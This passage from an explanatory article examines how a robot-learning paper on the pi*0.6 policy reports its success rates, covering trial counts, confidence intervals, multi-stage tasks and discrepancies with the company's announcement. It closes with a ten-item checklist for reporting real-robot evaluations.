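A reported success rate of 90% with a standard error of 3 points would imply about 100 trials. A standard error is only about half the margin of a 95% confidence interval, so error bars that show one standard error make results look more precise than they are.

#### The 97%

The highest success rate in the text comes from the narrowest test, which used one orange T-shirt. The shirt always started flat on the table, in a position from which an earlier version of the policy often folded it wrongly. Amin and colleagues chose this test to see whether practice could remove one specific mistake. It suits that purpose, but it doesn't measure how well the robot folds T-shirts in general.

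The paper gives no trial count for the 97%, but rounding sets a minimum. No fraction with a denominator below 29 rounds to 97%, so the team must have run at least 29 trials if it calculated the rate in the ordinary way. The interval depends heavily on the actual number:

| If the result was | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 28 of 29 | 83–99% |
| 97 of 100 | 92–99% |
| 291 of 300 | 94–98% |

If the true success rate were at the lower bound of the first interval, the robot would fail about one time in six, compared with about one time in eighteen at the lower bound of the last interval.

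The paper is also unclear about what data this policy was trained on. The main text says the policy learned without human corrections, while the appendix lists 658 correction episodes collected for the same experiment. The team may have collected the corrections and not used them, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

#### Boxes and button-up shirts

Amin and colleagues plot four stages of the box task separately: picking up a sheet, building the box, labelling it and placing it in a crate. They report success rates of about 90% for building and for labelling, and say that some failures remain, especially in placing the box. The separate rates make it hard to know how often the robot completes the whole task. If each stage's rate counts all trials, the overall rate can't be higher than the rate for the last stage. If it counts only trials that reached that stage, the rates multiply,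 and four stages at 90% would give an overall rate of 66%.

The laundry success rate, by contrast, probably understates how often the policy would succeed with a typical basket of laundry. The team trained the policy on 11 types of clothing but measured success only on button-up shirts, one of the hardest types, to reduce variation in the results. The rate therefore doesn't measure how well the policy handles the other ten types.

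#### The paper and the announcement

The two accounts of the espresso results don't match. The paper reports that practice more than doubled the number of successful drinks per hour and cut the failure rate by about half. Physical Intelligence's announcement says that the success rate also more than doubled. If the final success rate was 90%, halving the failure rate implies that the policy started at about 80%, while more than doubling the success rate implies that it started below 45%. The two accounts may compare against different earlier versions of the policy, but both attribute the gain to experience on the robot.

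The announcement also says the robot folded 50 new laundry items in an unfamiliar home and assembled 59 boxes in a factory. These are counts of completed items, not success rates. If the robot assembled 59 boxes in 59 attempts, its failure rate is probably below 5%. If it needed 70 attempts, its success rate was about 84%.

#### What is missing

Amin and colleagues had human raters judge each trial on several aspects of quality and combined these judgements into a success or failure. They don't report whether the raters knew which policy they were watching, how often the raters agreed, or whether the policies ran in random order on the same days. They also don't report how they chose the final checkpoint or whether they excluded any trials.

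A later conference version, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), adds the quality criteria, such as damage to the box and the neatness of a fold, and states that the team tested each policy in the same setting where it had practised. The success rates therefore apply to familiar surroundings. The demonstration in an unfamiliar home was separate and has no success rate.

The main claim, that practice made the robot faster and more reliable, still looks credible. The speed gains are large and appear on several tasks, and the long recordings support them. The exact success rates are much less certain. A company thinking of buying such a robot would need the number of trials and the success rate for the whole task to estimate how often someone would have to step in.

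### A reporting checklist

A paper that reports a real-robot success rate should include:

1. The success rule, the time limit, and how a trial counts if a person steps in.
2. The number of successes and trials for every condition, including any task the lab tried and dropped.
3. The starting positions, how the lab chose them, and whether they resemble the training data.
4. How many training runs and checkpoints the lab tested on the robot, and how it chose the one it reports.
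5. How much tuning each baseline received compared with the new method.
6. The order of the trials, and whether the people placing objects and scoring knew which policy was running.
7. Every excluded trial, with the reason.
8. A confidence interval for each rate and for each difference the paper makes a claim about.
9. Interventions, damage and other hard failures.
10. A file with the result of every trial, and videos of all of them or of a random sample.

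Much of this fits in a short paragraph. For the 57 matched pairs of mug trials described earlier, with the other details invented, it might read:

"The new version succeeded in 45 of 57 trials and the old one in 34 of 57 from the same starting conditions, a difference of 19 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 33). We chose the starting conditions and the success rule in advance. Software set the order of the trials, and the evaluator did not know which version was running. We trained each version once and tested only its final checkpoint. We excluded one trial of each version because of a camera fault and repeated both. The robot broke one mug with the old version and none with the new one."

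Most of the items take no extra robot time because the lab already has the information, so reviewers could ask for them even after the trials are over. The exceptions are random order, hidden policy names and a rule written in advance, which a lab can't add later.

Papers published at major conferences do not always give trial counts alongside their results. In the conference version of *π∗0.6*, published by Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, the main text shows success rates and standard errors but not the number of trials behind each bar.
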